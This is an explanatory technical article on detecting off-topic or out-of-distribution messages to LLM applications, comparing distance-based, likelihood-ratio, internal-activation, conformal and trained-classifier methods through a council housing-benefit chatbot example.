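Many text detectors replace ordinary distance with cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings and so ignores their lengths. The embeddings (1, 0) and (3, 0) are 2 apart in ordinary distance but have a cosine distance of 0, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine distance of 1. Cosine distance suits models that encode meaning in an embedding's direction. It needs no covariance matrix, so a deployer can use it with a few hundred examples, but unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it does not account for normal messages varying more in some directions than in others.

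### Subtracting a background distance

A message can be far from the reference set for reasons that have nothing to do with the application, such as spelling. Ren and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, use a relative Mahalanobis score that allows for this. It takes a second average and covariance matrix from a broad collection of general text and subtracts the distance to that background:

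relative score(z) = d²(z, normal messages) − d²(z, general text)

Suppose that the council computes both distances for four messages and gets the following (invented) numbers.

| Message | Distance² to housing-benefit questions | Distance² to general text | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent question in standard English | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| The same question in dialect | 38 | 36 | 2 |
| Request for a pasta recipe | 40 | 15 | 25 |
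| Random characters | 400 | 410 | −10 |

By plain distance, the dialect question is almost as far from the housing-benefit questions as the recipe is. Subtracting the background distance separates the two, because the dialect is unusual in both collections and the recipe is unusual only among housing-benefit questions. The subtraction can also hide anomalies. The random characters in the last row are so far from both collections that it removes nearly all of their distance, leaving them with the same score as the standard rent question. A council that used the relative score could also set a generous limit on the plain distance to catch such inputs.

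For Gaussian distributions, the subtraction ranks messages exactly as a likelihood ratio does, because the squared Mahalanobis distance is −2 times the log density plus a constant. Zhang and Wischik defend this kind of comparison, with general text standing in for the unwanted messages.

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) compares the plain and relative Mahalanobis distances, and the correction had mixed effects. For a model that summarises news, with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal texts, the plain distance accepted 40% of foreign texts and the relative distance accepted 23%. For a model that translates English into French, the correction raised the average AUROC from 0.71 to 0.79. But on legal texts it lowered the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.30, so the detector ranked a legal sentence as more normal than a normal sentence about 70% of the time. This would happen if legal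 sentences were further from the background data, which is web text, than from the translation data.

### What averaging over tokens loses

A language model produces an embedding for each token, so a detector has to combine these embeddings into one before it can measure a single distance. Ren and colleagues take their average. Hofmann and colleagues argue that averaging can discard the information the detector needs, and they give an example with two-token texts in two dimensions. Every normal text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every foreign text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The two kinds of text have no tokens in common, but every text averages about (0, 0), so no distance computed from the average can tell them apart.

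Averaging also reduces the effect of a short foreign passage on the score of a long text. If 15 tokens in a 300-token letter to the council contain an instruction to the model, they have 5% of the weight in the average.

Their method, AP-OOD, keeps the Mahalanobis distance but changes how the tokens are combined. They first rewrite the distance as a sum over directions. For suitable vectors w₁, …, w_D, where D is the number of dimensions,

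d² = Σⱼ (wⱼ · z̄ − wⱼ · μ)²

where z̄ is the average of the token embeddings and the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. They then replace z̄ with a weighted average that is different for each direction. The weight of token s in direction j is

exp(β zₛ · wⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(β zᵣ · wⱼ)

with the sum in the denominator running over all tokens r in the text. This is attention pooling, a version of the mechanism by which language models themselves give some tokens more weight than others. A token that points along wⱼ gets a large weight, and β controls how sharply the weights differ. AP-OOD replaces μ in the same way, using all the tokens in the normal data. If β is 0, every token counts equally and the method reduces to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, provided that it has as many directions as the embedding has dimensions.

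The two-token texts show the effect with the direction w = (1, 1) and β = 1. In a normal text, the products of the two tokens with w are 2 and −2, which give weights of 0.98 and 0.02 and a weighted average of 1.93. In a foreign text, both products are 0, so the weighted average is 0. The weighted average for the normal data as a whole is also 1.93, so the squared distance from it is 0 for the normal text and about 3.7 for the foreign one. Plain averaging gives a distance of 0 for both.

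AP-OOD learns its directions from normal data by minimising

(average d² over the normal texts) − Σⱼ log ‖wⱼ‖²

where ‖wⱼ‖ is the length of wⱼ. The first term keeps normal texts close to the reference. Without the second, the method could set every wⱼ to zero and give every text in the world a distance of 0. The language model itself stays unchanged throughout. The full version gives each direction several vectors instead of one, which lets it respond to more complicated patterns of tokens.

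### How AP-OOD performed

For summarisation, Hofmann and colleagues used a PEGASUS model fine-tuned to summarise BBC news articles. The out-of-distribution texts were articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, articles from 38 other news publications, Reddit posts and casual dialogues. For translation, they trained a smaller English-to-French model and tested it on eight collections, including software texts, film subtitles, the Koran and more news. They trained each detector on 100,000 normal texts.

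The table shows averages for detectors that use input embeddings. "Foreign accepted" is the share of foreign texts that pass when the detector accepts 95% of normal ones. These researchers call this FPR@95. Deep SVDD is a neural network that learns to map normal data into a small sphere.

| Method | Summarisation: AUROC | Summarisation: foreign accepted | Translation: AUROC | Translation: foreign accepted |
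|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.80 | 61% | 0.71 | 80% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.88 | 40% | 0.71 | 80% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.92 | 28% | 0.70 | 83% |
| AP-OOD | 0.99 | 5% | 0.75 | 75% |

The largest gain was on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which most resemble the BBC's. The Mahalanobis distance accepted 92% of them, while AP-OOD accepted 13%. On translation, all the detectors did poorly, though AP-OOD did best. It did a little better with embeddings from the model's output, but still accepted 70% of foreign sentences, which is too many for a useful filter.

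How well perplexity worked also depended on the task. Hofmann and colleagues computed the perplexity of the model's own output, which a deployer can do only after the model has generated it. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.64 on summarisation and 0.72 on translation, where it did slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance. They explain that a source sentence has few good translations, so high perplexity probably means the input is unfamiliar to the model. An article has many good summaries, and a model can spread its probability over them even when the input is familiar.

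Another experiment is closer to a general assistant. It used Pythia-160M, a small model that predicts the next token as current chatbots do, and took its normal data from the Pile, the broad collection on which the model was trained. With normal data this varied, the plain distances lost their advantage over perplexity. The perplexity of the input had an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.65 for nearest neighbours. AP-OOD reached 0.87 but still accepted 56% of foreign texts.

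A deployer should expect results a little worse than the headline figures, for two reasons. The researchers trained AP-OOD only on normal texts, but they chose its settings by testing candidates on a separate collection of general text that stood in for foreign inputs. A council without any examples of unwanted inputs would have to guess the settings, and a poor guess could let more of those inputs through. The researchers describe the method as relatively insensitive to β between 0.25 and 2, and the AUROC on summarisation did stay between 0.95 and 0.99, but the share of foreign texts accepted ranged from 4% to 18%.

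Training on examples of foreign text also helped more than using a better distance measure. On summarisation, an ordinary classifier trained on normal articles and 10,000 general web texts accepted 1.0% of foreign texts, compared with 4.7% for AP-OOD trained on normal texts alone. AP-OOD accepted 0.1% when it was also trained on the web texts. Hofmann and colleagues caution that the choice of examples shapes the boundary, which may be in the wrong place for other kinds of foreign text.

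Whether the council should want a detector this sensitive depends on which system it is protecting. CNN and BBC articles can report the same event, so they differ largely in style. That difference matters for a specialised summariser. Ren and colleagues found that a model trained on BBC articles sometimes summarised a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". The council's letter sorter could fail in a similar way, so AP-OOD would be a reasonable monitor for it. For the housing-benefit chatbot, sensitivity to style might be a drawback. None of these experiments measured whether a detector can ignore style and respond only to subject.

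### What each method needs

Computing time is rarely an obstacle to using these detectors. For a batch of 32 texts of 512 tokens each, Hofmann and colleagues measured 0.5 milliseconds for the Mahalanobis distance, 6.6 for AP-OOD, and 28 for the part of PEGASUS that reads the input. Writing the summaries took 35 seconds, so skipping the summary of a rejected article saves far more time than the check takes.

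A bigger constraint is that a council renting a commercial model may be unable to see its token probabilities or embeddings. It can run a small open model alongside and take the scores from that, which requires one extra pass over each message. The filter then measures how unusual a message is for the small model. This is acceptable for judging the message's subject, but it is weaker evidence of whether the commercial model will handle the message well.

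| Method | Data | Computation for each message | Model access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Normal messages to set the threshold | One pass through a scoring model | Token probabilities |
| Typicality test | Normal messages to estimate the entropy, and others to set the limits | One pass through a scoring model | Token probabilities from a model of normal data |
| Mahalanobis distance | More normal messages than the embedding has dimensions, preferably several times more | One embedding and one matrix calculation | One embedding per message |
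| Relative Mahalanobis distance | The same, plus a general collection of at least similar size | One embedding and two matrix calculations | One embedding per message |
| Nearest neighbour, with ordinary or cosine distance | Normal messages covering each kind of request, all kept in storage | One embedding and a comparison with every stored example | One embedding per message |
| AP-OOD | 100,000 normal texts in the main experiments, plus some foreign text to choose the settings | One pass through a model and a weighted average for each direction | An embedding for every token |

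## Detectors built into a specialised model

Suppose the council stops renting a commercial model and instead fine-tunes an open one on 5,000 past housing-benefit questions, each paired with the answer a member of staff gave. The council can use the training questions as a reference set, since they are examples of what the model is for. It can also read the model's internal activity, which companies that sell access to models usually hide, and compare the fine-tuned model with the base model.

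As with any reference set, the council has to remove recipe requests first. It should also keep several hundred questions out of the training and use them to set the threshold. The model may fit its training questions unusually closely, so a threshold based on them would be too strict for new questions.

A common way to fine-tune is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The council can get the base model back by switching off the additional weights, so it doesn't need to store a separate copy of the base model.

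### Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base

The simplest detector uses the probabilities that the two models give to a message. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, score a text x by the ratio

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

so that a higher score means a more unusual text. This is the likelihood ratio that Zhang and Wischik defended, and both of them worked on this paper too. The base model stands in for the unwanted messages, on the assumption that those are ordinary human language about other things.

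In practice it is easier to subtract logarithms than to divide tiny probabilities. The table gives invented values for five messages to the council.

| Message | Log probability, base | Log probability, fine-tuned | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent question | −40 | −28 | −12 |
| Long letter about arrears | −600 | −520 | −80 |
| Passport question | −38 | −41 | 3 |
| "June" | −9 | −8 | −1 |
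| Random characters | −200 | −199 | −1 |

The rent question is exp(12), or about 163,000, times as probable under the fine-tuned model as under the base model. The passport question is about 20 times as probable under the base model as under the fine-tuned model, so it gets the highest score. A detector that used only the fine-tuned model's log probability would have rated the letter about arrears the strangest of the five, only because it is long.

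Length had this effect in one of Zhang and colleagues' tests. Their normal data was 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to internet discussion groups, and the foreign data was single sentences from film reviews. The likelihood from a single Llama 2 model had an AUROC of 0.008, so nearly every film sentence looked more normal than nearly every post. The ratio had an AUROC of 1.000. Perplexity would have avoided much of the problem, since it averages over tokens.

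The ratio also did well when the foreign texts were similar in form to the normal ones. On SNIPS, a set of requests to a voice assistant, the researchers treated questions about the weather and restaurant bookings as foreign, and the ratio had an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.912 for the likelihood alone. On CLINC150, the collection with 150 purposes, its AUROC was 0.917. A method that also used labels for the purpose of each training message scored 0.982 there, so a council that has already sorted its questions by topic has good reason to use those labels. Using a model with 13 billion parameters instead of 7 billion made no real difference.

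The assumption about ordinary language fails for some unwanted messages. Zhang and colleagues tried the method on spam, fine-tuning only on legitimate messages. It worked on the Enron emails, where the ratio had an AUROC of 0.991 and the likelihood 0.721. On text messages the likelihood did better, with 0.960 against 0.866 for the ratio. Spammers deliberately misspell words to get past filters, and misspelled words are improbable under both models, so dividing one probability by the other removes most of the evidence. Like the relative Mahalanobis score, the ratio also misses random characters, and it would probably miss the gibberish from automated attacks, so the council should keep a perplexity limit as well. Fine-tuning the second model on examples of spam raised the ratio's AUROC on text messages to 1.000.

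Short questions are a more serious problem for a chatbot. In the table, "June" has a score near zero because the two models' probabilities can differ only a little over one word. Zhang and colleagues tested MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on maths problems, with general-knowledge questions as the foreign data. The ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.21 on one pair of collections, far worse than chance.

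Letting the fine-tuned model answer first and scoring the answer gave better results. A specialised model often gives a peculiar answer when the question is outside its field. When asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, MetaMath calculated that 30 of 50 states is 60% and concluded that the answer was 30. Using the ratio for the answer raised the AUROC from 0.21 to 0.64, and a variant that used the probability of the answer given the question reached 0.74. But with a model specialised in law, tested against the same general-knowledge questions, the ratio for the answer scored 0.91 and the variant 0.39. The council would need to test both versions on some unwanted questions of its own to find out which suits its model.

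### Whether fine-tuning helps or harms detection

The likelihood ratio depends on fine-tuning, but fine-tuning can damage a detector that measures distances between embeddings. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) showed this in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* with RoBERTa, a fairly small language model often used for embeddings. They compared the original model with versions trained to sort the newsgroup posts by topic, scoring each text by its Mahalanobis distance to the average embedding of the nearest topic. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of newsgroup posts. The detector accepted none of the texts from RTE, an unrelated collection, when it used the original model, but 24.8% of them when it used the best fine-tuned version.

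Uppaal and colleagues attribute the damage to how training moves the embeddings. The original model puts all the newsgroup posts in one compact cluster, well away from other kinds of text. Training a classifier splits that cluster into one for each topic and pushes the new clusters apart, and foreign texts end up in the gaps. The damage increased with more training. Under one training method, the AUROC fell from 0.955 after one pass through the data to 0.919 after ten, so the researchers recommend stopping early. They also tried leaving the embeddings unchanged and training only the final layer, which chooses a topic, but accuracy reached only 61%, compared with 86% when they trained the whole model.

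The perfect scores probably overstate how well the original model would do on the council's messages. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.008 on newsgroup posts and film sentences, so reversing its sign would have given 0.992. A detector that measured little except length could therefore do almost perfectly on this pair. Length doesn't explain everything, since RoBERTa also scored 0.990 on complete film reviews, which are much longer. But a pasta request and a rent question are about equally long, and these tests give little evidence of how well distance would separate them.

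The result reversed when normal and foreign texts came from the same source. Uppaal and colleagues split a collection of news items by category and treated some categories as foreign. The original model's embeddings for the two groups overlapped heavily, and the detector accepted 94% of the foreign items. Fine-tuning the model reduced this to 47%. This test is closer to the council's difficulty with the passport question.

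Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) dispute that the damage is inevitable. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, they trained LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters to write the category name as text, which is closer to how the models originally learned than attaching a classifier, as Uppaal and colleagues had done. Detection then stayed stable as training continued and accuracy improved, and fine-tuning helped considerably with out-of-distribution texts from the same domain.

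Without fine-tuning, only the largest model handled such texts reasonably well. One test used banking requests and treated those for half of the purposes (such as transfers) as normal and the rest (such as balances) as foreign. With cosine distance and a threshold that accepted 95% of normal requests, the 7-billion-parameter model accepted 59% of the foreign ones and the 65-billion-parameter model accepted 20%. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning can improve detection, but it appears to be summarising this study.

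The two studies agree about texts from the same domain but disagree about whether fine-tuning must harm the detection of very different texts. They used different models and different kinds of training, so neither study shows which of these caused the disagreement. Uppaal and colleagues' warning applies most directly to the council's letter sorter, which has a classifier. The council's chatbot learns by writing answers, as Liu and colleagues' models did. If the council used LoRA, it could measure distances with the additional weights switched off to catch recipes, and again with them on to catch passport questions. It would have to test whether combining the two measurements works better than using either alone.

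### Drawing boxes around normal activity

Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) go further in *LoRA-BAM* by changing the fine-tuning to make detection easier. Wherever LoRA modifies a layer, one small matrix reduces the layer's input to a short list of numbers, and another expands that list into a correction to the layer's output. Their detector uses the short list, which had 32 numbers in their experiment. Fine-tuning acts on the layer only through these numbers, so they are a sensible place to look for what is particular to the domain.

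The researchers run every training question through the model, collect its list of numbers, and group similar lists into clusters. They then put a box around each cluster by recording the lowest value l and the highest value u in every dimension. A new question that falls outside every box is out of distribution. Because a tight box would reject many harmless variations, they extend its limits to

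l − Δσ and u + Δσ

where σ is the cluster's standard deviation in that dimension and Δ is a setting that the deployer chooses.

Suppose the lists have only two numbers. The council's rent questions lie between 1 and 3 in the first dimension and between 4 and 5 in the second, and its questions about appeals lie between 7 and 9 in the first and between 1 and 2 in the second. A message at (5, 3) is outside both boxes, so the detector flags it. But (5, 3) is halfway between the centres of the boxes, so if the two groups were equally large, a detector that measured distance from a single average could treat it as the most normal message. If σ is 0.5 in the first dimension of the rent box and Δ is 1, the box widens to between 0.5 and 3.5 in that dimension, and a rent question at (3.3, 4.5) is no longer flagged.

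Boxes become stricter as the number of dimensions grows, because a message has to be within the limits in all of them. If legitimate questions each had an independent 1% chance of falling outside the limits in each of 32 dimensions, the detector would reject 28% of them. Rewording a legitimate question can also get it rejected. With Δ at 0.2 and ordinary fine-tuning, the detector rejected 64% of reworded legitimate questions.

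For this reason, Wu and colleagues had another language model paraphrase the training questions and added a penalty to the fine-tuning:

loss = usual training loss + λ × (distance between the lists for a question and its paraphrase)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The model thus learns to represent "My rent went up in June" and "I've been paying more rent since June" in nearly the same way.

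They tested the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, fine-tuned on 100 medical questions. The table shows the percentage of questions that each detector flagged when it was meant to accept 95% of normal ones. All three detectors used the model trained with the penalty.

| Questions | Boxes | Mahalanobis | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded medical (should pass) | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Anatomy | 55 | 25 | 17 |
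| Biology | 58 | 49 | 41 |
| Nutrition | 91 | 35 | 26 |
| Law | 95 | 96 | 97 |
| Computer science | 84 | 77 | 81 |

The boxes did best on subjects close to medicine. Each of the five foreign subjects had only 100 questions, but the differences on anatomy and nutrition are too large to be chance. The improvement doesn't come from the boxes alone. Without the penalty and with Δ at 1, the boxes flagged 9% of reworded questions, 34% of biology questions and 54% of computer science questions, while the Mahalanobis distance flagged 6%, 52% and 97%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one small model with few repetitions, and they plan to try models of up to 70 billion parameters.

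### Switching off neurons until the answer changes

In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) use the robustness of a specialised model's answer to detect questions outside its domain. Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated concepts (they are polysemantic), and the model spreads each concept over many neurons. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a specialised model has more of this redundancy for subjects in its domain. If so, its answers to questions outside that domain should change after fewer neurons are switched off.

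Their detector first gets the model's normal answer and lists the 30 neurons that were most active in one layer at the answer's last token. It switches off five of them, has the model answer again, and asks GPT-4o-mini whether the new answer means the same as the original. If it does, the detector switches off five more, and so on up to 30. The smallest fraction of the layer's neurons that changes the answer is the dropout tolerance, and the anomaly score is

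score = 1 − dropout tolerance

The researchers repeat this in an early, a middle and a late layer, so one message can require up to 18 extra answers. GPT-4o-mini has to compare each of these with the original. At 10,000 messages a day, the council might have to generate 180,000 extra answers that would not be sent to tenants.

### Turning a score into a bound on false alarms

A score such as 0.998 doesn't tell the council whether to flag a message. Gupta and colleagues convert theirs into a p-value by conformal calibration, a method that works with any anomaly score, including a likelihood ratio or a distance. It requires n legitimate questions that the council kept out of the training. If a new message has the score s, then

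p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1)

If 3 of 99 calibration questions score at least as high as the new message, p is 4/100, or 0.04. A council that flags every message with a p-value of 0.05 or less would flag this one.

To see what this achieves, put the new message among the 99 calibration questions and rank all 100 by score. Suppose that the new message is legitimate and exchangeable with the others, which means that every order in which the 100 could have arrived is equally probable. It then has the same chance of taking any of the 100 places. Its p-value is 0.05 or less only if it is among the five highest, which happens 5% of the time. More generally, for any threshold ε,

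probability that a legitimate message has p ≤ ε is at most ε

The 1 in the numerator counts the new message itself. Ties can only raise the p-value, so they don't break the bound. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the council needs at least 19 calibration questions to flag anything at 5% and at least 199 to flag anything at 0.5%. The first threshold allows about 490 false alarms a day on average among the council's 9,790 legitimate daily messages, and the second allows about 49.

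Exchangeability is a slightly weaker requirement than independent draws from the same distribution. It holds if the calibration questions are a random sample from the same stream as the new messages, but fails if the stream changes, for instance when the council introduces a new form. It also generally fails if training questions are used for calibration, because the model has already learned from them.

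The bound applies to legitimate messages as a whole. If 2% of them were in Polish, the filter could flag all of those and 3% of the rest and still keep the overall rate below 5%.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch anything. If the council replaced the anomaly score with a random number, the bound would still hold, and the filter would flag about 5% of attacks and 5% of everything else. The detection rate depends on whether unwanted messages get higher scores, which can't be determined from legitimate calibration questions.

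### How the dropout detector performed

Gupta and colleagues get a p-value from each of the three layers and combine them by doubling their average. The three values come from the same message and can be related in any way, so a plain average would not preserve the bound, but twice the average does. For p-values of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08, the average is 0.05 and the combined value is 0.10, so the message passes at 5% even though the layer with 0.02 would have flagged it on its own.

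They tested EYE-LLaMA, a model specialised in eye medicine, and MentaLLaMA, which analyses mental health in social media posts. The foreign data were questions about COVID-19 and questions from MedMCQA, a collection of medical entrance exam questions. The table gives the AUROC for three versions of the detector.

| Version | Eye model, COVID-19 | Eye model, exams | Mental health model, COVID-19 | Mental health model, exams |
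|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the early layer | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| p-value from the early layer | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Combined p-value | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The jump between the first two rows is hard to explain, because converting a score into a p-value keeps the messages in the same order, apart from ties, and AUROC depends only on that order. The improvement must come from some other difference between the two procedures, perhaps in how they treat messages whose answer never changed. The raw scores, which test the redundancy idea most directly, were barely better than chance for the eye model. All the baselines were variants of the dropout method, so the results don't show whether the dropout method is better than a likelihood ratio or a simple distance.

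The detector also seems to respond to the form of a question. In the eye model, 41% of the questions whose answers changed after ten neurons or fewer were multiple-choice, compared with 10% of those that needed more than 30. The exam questions are all multiple-choice and the COVID-19 questions are all open, which may be why the exam questions were easier to detect. A tenant's yes-or-no question to the council could look more foreign to such a detector than a request for an explanation.

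Wu and colleagues say they used MedMCQA as the normal data for their box detector, although their results table calls it MedQA. MedMCQA's 21 subjects include anatomy, according to Gupta and colleagues. If the normal data was MedMCQA, some of the anatomy questions that the detector rejected were arguably within the model's domain.

The false alarm rate stayed within the bound at every threshold for the eye model, but exceeded it at some of the higher thresholds for the mental health model. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to calibration data that didn't represent the training distribution well enough. Their rule for unchanged answers may also have contributed. When 30 neurons aren't enough to change the answer, the detector leaves that layer out of the combination, which excludes the layers where the message looked most normal. This happened to 44% of calibration questions in the eye model's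 late layer. If no layer gives a p-value, the message passes, so a foreign question with a very stable answer gets through. That happened with 3% of the eye model's questions.

### Following features from layer to layer

Shaheen and Mendelson's detector also uses the model's internal activity, but it needs no fine-tuning. It relies on sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that represent a layer's activity as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as business acquisitions. A deployer can apply the detector to an open model for which someone has already published sparse autoencoders. Shaheen and Mendelson used Gemma 2, with about 16,000 features per layer.

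For each message, they average the features over all tokens, discard those that are common in every kind of text, and keep the ten strongest in each layer. They then count, over the normal messages, how often feature i in one layer occurs together with feature j in the next. The estimated probability of a transition is

p(j | i) = (count of i followed by j + α) / (count of all transitions from i + αD)

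where D is the number of features and α is a small constant that prevents a probability of zero. The anomaly score is the average of −log p over all pairs of active features in neighbouring layers.

Suppose a feature for housing costs starts 1,000 transitions in the council's questions, and 80 of them lead to a feature for official deadlines. With α at 0.01, the transition from housing costs to official deadlines has a probability of 0.069 and adds 2.7 to the total before averaging. A transition from housing costs to a feature for cooking, which never occurred, adds 11.7.

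The transitions carry information that the individual features don't. In an early version that only checked whether a pattern had occurred in the normal data, single features gave an average AUROC of 0.84, pairs from neighbouring layers 0.92, and sequences of three 0.91. More elaborate sequence models did no better than the simple counts. The autoencoders mattered more, since one of those sequence models scored 0.91 with their features and 0.75 with the model's raw activity.

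The researchers also ran the likelihood ratio on the same models, allowing a direct comparison. The table gives the AUROC for the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Each AG News figure is the average of four tests, each treating one news category as normal and the others as foreign.

| Normal and foreign data | Transitions, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Ratio, 2B | Ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
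| Newsgroup posts and film reviews | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| AG News categories | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| SNIPS | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| CLINC150 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The ratio did better on very different texts and on CLINC150, but the transitions did much better on AG News. This may be because fine-tuning on business news makes all news more probable, so the ratio changes little when the subject changes to sport. If so, the transitions are worth trying for a council whose unwanted messages mostly come from tenants asking about other council services, because those messages will share much of their wording with housing-benefit questions.

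Readable feature labels might also help staff understand why the detector passed or flagged a message. Shaheen and Mendelson looked at articles from outside the normal category that their detector had rated as very normal. When business news was the normal data, one of these was a science and technology article about a computer company's quarterly loss, and its transitions involved acquisitions and financial reporting. The mistake was understandable because the article could have belonged to either category.

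The explanations are less reliable than this example suggests. For each article, the researchers picked out the transitions that added most to the anomaly score. These are the least normal transitions, so they can't explain why the total was low. The feature labels can also be wrong. For an article about Microsoft's messaging software, two of the transitions led to a feature whose label referred to electron interactions and superconductivity.

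## Classifiers trained to recognise off-topic prompts

Most of the detectors described so far learn only from normal messages. A deployer can also collect messages the application should reject and train a classifier to distinguish them from normal ones. The classifier can then predict whether a message is about housing benefit, not just whether it is unusual. Unwanted examples are hard to collect because they could be about anything and a new application hasn't received any yet.

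### Out-of-scope requests and borrowed text

Developers of voice assistants and banking chatbots faced this problem before large language models were common. Their systems sorted each request into one of a fixed list of intents, such as transferring money or checking a balance, and, like the council's letter sorter, had no category for anything else. For *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to write 22,500 requests covering 150 intents, and collected another 1,200 that fitted none. This dataset is CLINC150, which was used in the earlier tests.

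The out-of-scope requests took a lot of work to collect. Even when workers were given prompts about subjects outside the 150 intents, only about 69% of the requests they wrote were out of scope, so someone who knew all the intents had to check them.

Larson and colleagues tested three ways to detect out-of-scope requests: adding "out of scope" as a 151st intent, setting a threshold on the classifier's confidence, and putting a separate yes-or-no classifier before the intent classifier. BERT, a language model from 2018, chose the right intent for 96.9% of in-scope requests. With 100 out-of-scope training examples as the 151st intent, it caught only 40% of out-of-scope requests, and with 250 examples it caught 59%. The best system they tested caught 66%. For the yes-or-no classifier, they also tried adding 14,750 Wikipedia sentences as out-of-scope training examples. BERT caught 40% of out-of-scope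 requests this way, and 47% when they instead balanced the two classes by discarding in-scope examples.

Borrowed text worked much better in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. The method takes a classifier like the council's letter sorter and trains it further to be unsure about foreign text. It minimises

(average of −log f_y(x) over normal texts) + λ × (average of −(1/k) Σ log f_c(x′) over borrowed texts)

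where f_c is the probability that the classifier gives to category c, y is the correct category, k is the number of categories, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Suppose the sorter gives a Wikipedia sentence probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for its three categories. The sentence adds 2.03 to the second average. If the sorter gave each category one third, the sentence would add 1.10, the lowest possible value. After training, low confidence is a better sign that a letter doesn't belong.

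The researchers used sentences from Wikipedia as training examples of foreign text, then tested on other kinds of foreign text. With the threshold set to catch 90% of foreign texts, the false alarm rate fell from 42% to 5% for a classifier of newsgroup posts and from 75% to 27% for a classifier of film reviews.

Results depended on the choice of borrowed text. Text more like the normal text worked significantly better, because otherwise the network could separate the two by some easy cue unrelated to subject. This may be what went wrong with Larson and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences, since an encyclopedia sentence doesn't read like a request to an assistant. Variety also mattered. In a test on images, increasing the categories of outlier from ten to thirty improved detection, but going beyond fifty barely helped. Real photographs also worked much better than artificial ones from a generative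 network. That comparison is weak evidence about synthetic text today, because the generators of 2018 couldn't write usable text.

### The Government Technology Agency study

Chua and colleagues wanted a filter that was ready before an application had any users. They defined "off-topic" and listed awkward cases, such as attempts to get around the scope. They then gave GPT-4o detailed instructions to invent system prompts and, for each one, on-topic and off-topic user prompts. For variety, they changed the domain and style, inserted random words, and adjusted the settings that control how predictable the model's output is. GPT-4o wrote more than two million pairs of system prompt and user prompt, half of them off-topic. The researchers report using about 17,000 of these pairs for training and validation.

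Their classifier receives both prompts and estimates the probability that the user prompt is irrelevant to the system prompt. One classifier can therefore serve many applications, and the council could in principle add parking to its scope by editing the system prompt, without retraining the classifier.

Chua and colleagues built two versions, a bi-encoder and a cross-encoder. The bi-encoder embeds the system prompt and the user's message separately, then compares the embeddings. Because the council's system prompt rarely changes, the bi-encoder could reuse most of the work on it for every message. It uses a small embedding model with 33 million parameters and adds trained layers that combine the two embeddings. The cross-encoder joins the prompts into a single text and processes them together, so it can relate individual words from the start. If the system prompt excludes council tax, for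 instance, the cross-encoder can connect that exclusion directly with a question about a council tax bill. However, it has to process the system prompt again for each message.

The table shows results on 17,201 held-out pairs, again written by GPT-4o.

| Method | F1 | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Bi-encoder | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to label each prompt | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
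| GPT-4o, told to refuse off-topic prompts | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Nearest neighbour, with six examples | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Cosine similarity of the two prompts | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The trained classifiers did far better than a cosine threshold, though part of the gap comes from where the researchers set that threshold. The cosine score had an AUROC of 0.89, so a stricter threshold would have caught more than 42% of off-topic prompts, with some loss of precision. GPT-4o mini matched the bi-encoder's F1 without any training for the task, so the small classifiers are attractive more for their price and speed than for their accuracy. On an NVIDIA T4, a modest graphics processor, the bi-encoder handled 2,216 pairs a minute and the cross-encoder 1,919. Either could check the council's 10,000 daily messages in about five minutes.

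These scores are high partly because GPT-4o wrote both the training pairs and the test pairs, so a classifier that had learned patterns in GPT-4o's writing would do well on the test. Chua and colleagues checked for this with pairs from other models. On 326 pairs from Gemini Pro 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both classifiers had an F1 of 0.99. On 29,635 pairs from Llama 3.1 405B, the cross-encoder had an F1 of 0.96. The published F1 for the bi-encoder on that set is 0.99, but its precision of 0.97 and detection rate of 0.90 give an F1 of 0.93.

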